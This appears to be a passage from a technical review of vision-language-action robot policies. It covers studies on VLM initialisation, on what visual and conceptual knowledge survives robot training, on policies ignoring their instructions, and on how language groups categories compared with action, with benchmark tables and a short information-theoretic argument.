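*VLM4VLA* tested seven ways of teaching a VLM more about robot scenes before turning it into a policy, including training on pointing, spatial questions and robot planning. None improved the policy's Calvin score. Training on one data set raised a model's accuracy on that data set's test questions by 60% but made the policy slightly worse.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, examined the same step in more detail. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about robot scenes, turned it into a policy, and compared that policy with ones that started from an unmodified VLM and from random weights.

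| Starting point | Libero-10 | SimplerEnv | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 66.6% | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Unmodified VLM | 92.4% | 45.8% | 49.5% |
| VLM trained to locate named objects | 95.6% | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| VLM trained on planning and reasoning | 95.2% | 37.8% | 47.5% |

The unmodified VLM accounts for most of the performance. Training on the extra questions helped on one benchmark and mostly hurt on another. The table's results come from LoRA, which makes small updates, but when Lin and colleagues updated all the weights on the object-locating questions, success on RoboCasa fell to 45.0%, below the unmodified model's rate.

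The two studies changed their models for different purposes, which may explain why one found that the encoder must change and the other that the VLM should stay close to its original state. Answering questions doesn't teach a model to control an arm, so updating all the weights for question answering can destroy something useful. When Lin and colleagues used robot recordings in the first stage, updating all the weights did help on RoboCasa (52.0%), though LoRA helped more (54.0%). Both studies' results fit the view that visual features need to be trained on movement data without losing too much of what they had.

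Absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 44.4% on Libero-10 in *VLM4VLA* and 92.4% in Lin and colleagues' later study. Even their policy with random starting weights reached 66.6%, higher than the best of the nine VLM-based policies in *VLM4VLA*, which reached 55.8%.

Starting from random weights also removes the training on captions, the language model's text, and question answering all at once, so the drop of 26 to 41 points in success rate can't show what the captions contributed. It doesn't show that robots need a VLM for such tasks either, because the compact CoRP policy, which has none, matched much larger VLAs on LIBERO.

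### Acting on words absent from the robot data

The encoder comparisons hardly tested whether a policy can act on a name that its demonstrations never used. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* with emojis, which are common online but almost absent from robot data. In simulation, the robot had to put a cube on whichever of three emoji cards was named. The demonstrations used 100 emojis, and the tests used 100 others. The researchers scored execution (whether the cube landed on any card) separately from recognition (whether it was the right card), so failing to place the cube did not count as a recognition error.

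Their basic policy followed the design of π0, using PaliGemma and its SigLIP encoder. On a real robot, in the simpler task of touching the named emoji, the policy gave these results.

| Training method | Touched some emoji | Chose the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| VLM frozen during the first robot training | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Emoji recognition practised alongside robot training | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
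| Movements predicted as bins | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Summaries of movement predicted as well | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Guessing would get 10 of 30 right, so the basic policy had learned to touch emojis but hardly used its knowledge of them. In a separate check, PaliGemma itself correctly described 89% of the test emojis, so robot training had either erased that knowledge or left the policy unable to use it to choose its movements.

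In simulation, a policy built directly on the VLM chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but it needed 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up and place a cube, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the basic policy. The best method on the real robot included practice at recognising emojis printed in the same tabletop scene. Practice on plain emoji pictures didn't help, so this method may work only when designers know in advance what the robot will need to recognise.

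Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested many more kinds of knowledge in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*. They converted 1,720 questions from VLM tests into choices between two pictures on a tabletop, and the robot answered by placing a cube on one of them. This extends a design from *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), where a robot puts a carrot on the board that shows the named concept. Each question ran twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a policy that always chose the left side would score 50%. The table compares three VLAs with Prismatic, the VLM from which OpenVLA was built.

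| Category | Prismatic, answering in words | OpenVLA | π0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 81% |
| State | 61% | 49% | 48% | 59% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% | 48% | 80% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 38% | 94% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 45% | 77% |

OpenVLA, π0 and Magma all kept their knowledge of colour after robot training. OpenVLA and π0, trained almost entirely on robot data, were close to chance on nearly everything else. Magma, trained on robot data together with images and text, kept most of its knowledge. Two other policies with mixed training did much worse than Magma, so mixed data alone doesn't explain its results.

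State and counting need a different explanation, because even the strongest VLMs in the study reached only 69% on state and 65% on counting, so a VLA had little ability to lose. This fits the poor results of image-text encoders on the same distinctions.

The comparison with VLMs is also flawed, because the written test evidently failed to measure what PaliGemma can recognise. PaliGemma scored about 50% in every category when it answered in words, including 47% on colour, but π0, which is built on PaliGemma, scored 86% on colour by acting.

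Linear probes suggest that some of the missing knowledge is still inside the policies. Kachaev and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from each layer, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In π0, probe accuracy was 65% at the best layer of the VLM part and 55% at the best layer of the action part. In Magma, it was 75% and 73%.

Some methods handle unfamiliar objects better by locating them explicitly. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tests policies with one named object and four distractors, all from categories missing from the robot data. A version of π0 that first isolates the relevant object beat every other policy by a wide margin.

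All of these tests measure the knowledge of a whole VLM. None of them replaces SigLIP with an encoder trained without captions, so they can't show how much of that knowledge comes from the image encoder and how much from the language model.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy can't benefit from knowing what a ladle is if it never uses the word "ladle". Robot data often give it little reason to. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H(x | y) be the average uncertainty about x once y is known. *APT* (2026) derives this bound:

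$$0 \;\le\; H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The middle part is how much the best possible training loss falls when the policy can use the instruction. This reduction can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene show one task and 5% show another, that uncertainty is 0.95 × ln(1/0.95) + 0.05 × ln(1/0.05), or about 0.20. With ten equally common tasks, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. If each scene has only one task, it is zero, and using the instruction can't lower the best possible loss. The argument resembles Lo's explanation of weak binding, in which swapped captions are too rare to matter.

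Like CoRP, a policy tested in *LangForce* (2026) hardly needs instructions on some benchmarks. On 24 household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but changed the tasks, such as by asking for an object that had only been part of the background to be picked up. The table gives success rates for three VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with a different action output.

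| Policy | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When a new instruction named an object absent from π0.5's LIBERO training, the policy touched that object in 20.7% of attempts and finished the task in 6.9%. Familiar objects caused some of the failures. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policy had been trained to pick up in each scene, average success on one set of new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

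They also found a partial remedy that leaves the VLA unchanged. They compute the action twice, once with the instruction and once with a policy that uses only the image, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}})$$

With ω above 1, the instruction counts for more. This raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%.

A policy may respond to words without connecting them to what the camera shows. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy trained with red objects low in the scene. When the red object was at the top, the word "red" still triggered a downward movement.

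Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found the same kind of habit in π0.5 and traced it inside the network. They swapped the requested object with another one, and five of six VLAs almost always went to the requested object's usual place. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, although it had located the object, since the vectors for the object's name drew heavily on the image patches that showed its new position.

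In π0.5 the instruction affects the movement by two routes. Image vectors can take in the words, and the action expert then reads the image vectors. The action expert can also read the words directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time, using a stricter count under which the unmodified policy reached the object 29 times in 200:

- Without the route through the image, it never reached the moved object.
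- Without the direct route, it reached the object 64 times. With objects in their usual places, it still succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts.

So the VLM's ability to find a named object guides the arm, but a memorised link between words and places often overrides it. Strengthening the image route during each step of action generation, while removing the direct route, raised full task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a benchmark of moved objects. The same method would do little for π0, where neither block produced any reaches to the moved object and the name's vectors did not track its new location.

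### Categories learned by acting

The argument from captions depends on the assumption that the categories people write about are also useful for acting. One way to test this is to train an agent that learns words only through action, and see whether it groups them as language does. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, did this in BabyAI, a simple grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent learned from 10,000 demonstrations of 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". Its word embeddings had no meaning at first, so only the need to choose the right action could shape them.

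For each instruction, they found the 15 others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many were also among the 15 nearest in another model. The overlap was 0.70 for the language models Llama and DeepSeek, 0.66 for BLIP, 0.35 for the older language model BERT and 0.31 for CLIP's text encoder. Random embeddings gave 0.13.

Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures, but a common grouping by verb phrase could also explain the agreement they found. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Two models that agreed only in grouping instructions by verb phrase would share, on average, 15/17 (0.88) of their 15 nearest neighbours but only 5/17 (0.29) of their nearest five. The language models and BLIP shared about 0.25 of the nearest five with the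 agent.

CLIP's five nearest neighbors overlapped with the agent's at a rate of 0.05, the rate expected by chance. This would happen if CLIP placed "pick up the red ball" next to "escape from the red ball" because both mention the same object. That grouping suits captions, which mainly name what is in a picture, but the two instructions require opposite actions from an agent. BLIP was also trained on image-caption pairs, and its neighbors overlapped much more with the agent's, so training on captions alone can't explain CLIP's result. BLIP learned to write captions as well as match them to images, which may have made it more sensitive to verbs. The comparison covers only text embeddings, so it can't show whether CLIP's image features group scenes in a way that suits action.

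Robot movements reflect some of the categories that verbs express. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, trained classifiers to guess the verb in each instruction from 27,271 recordings of a real robot. The arm's movement added 0.059 bits of information about the verb beyond what the first and last images gave, and the images added 0.282 bits beyond what the movement gave. Most of what distinguished the verbs was therefore visible in the result, but verbs such as "move" and "put" also depended on how the arm moved.

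Policies that convert movements into word-like codes lose part of this information, because the codes are usually trained only to reproduce the movement accurately. Li and colleagues also trained the codes so that a frozen VLM could generate the instruction from them. In SimplerEnv, average success rose from 42.7% with ordinary learned codes to 71.9%. Here language helped by organising the robot's movements, which SigLIP's training on captions of still photographs did not cover.
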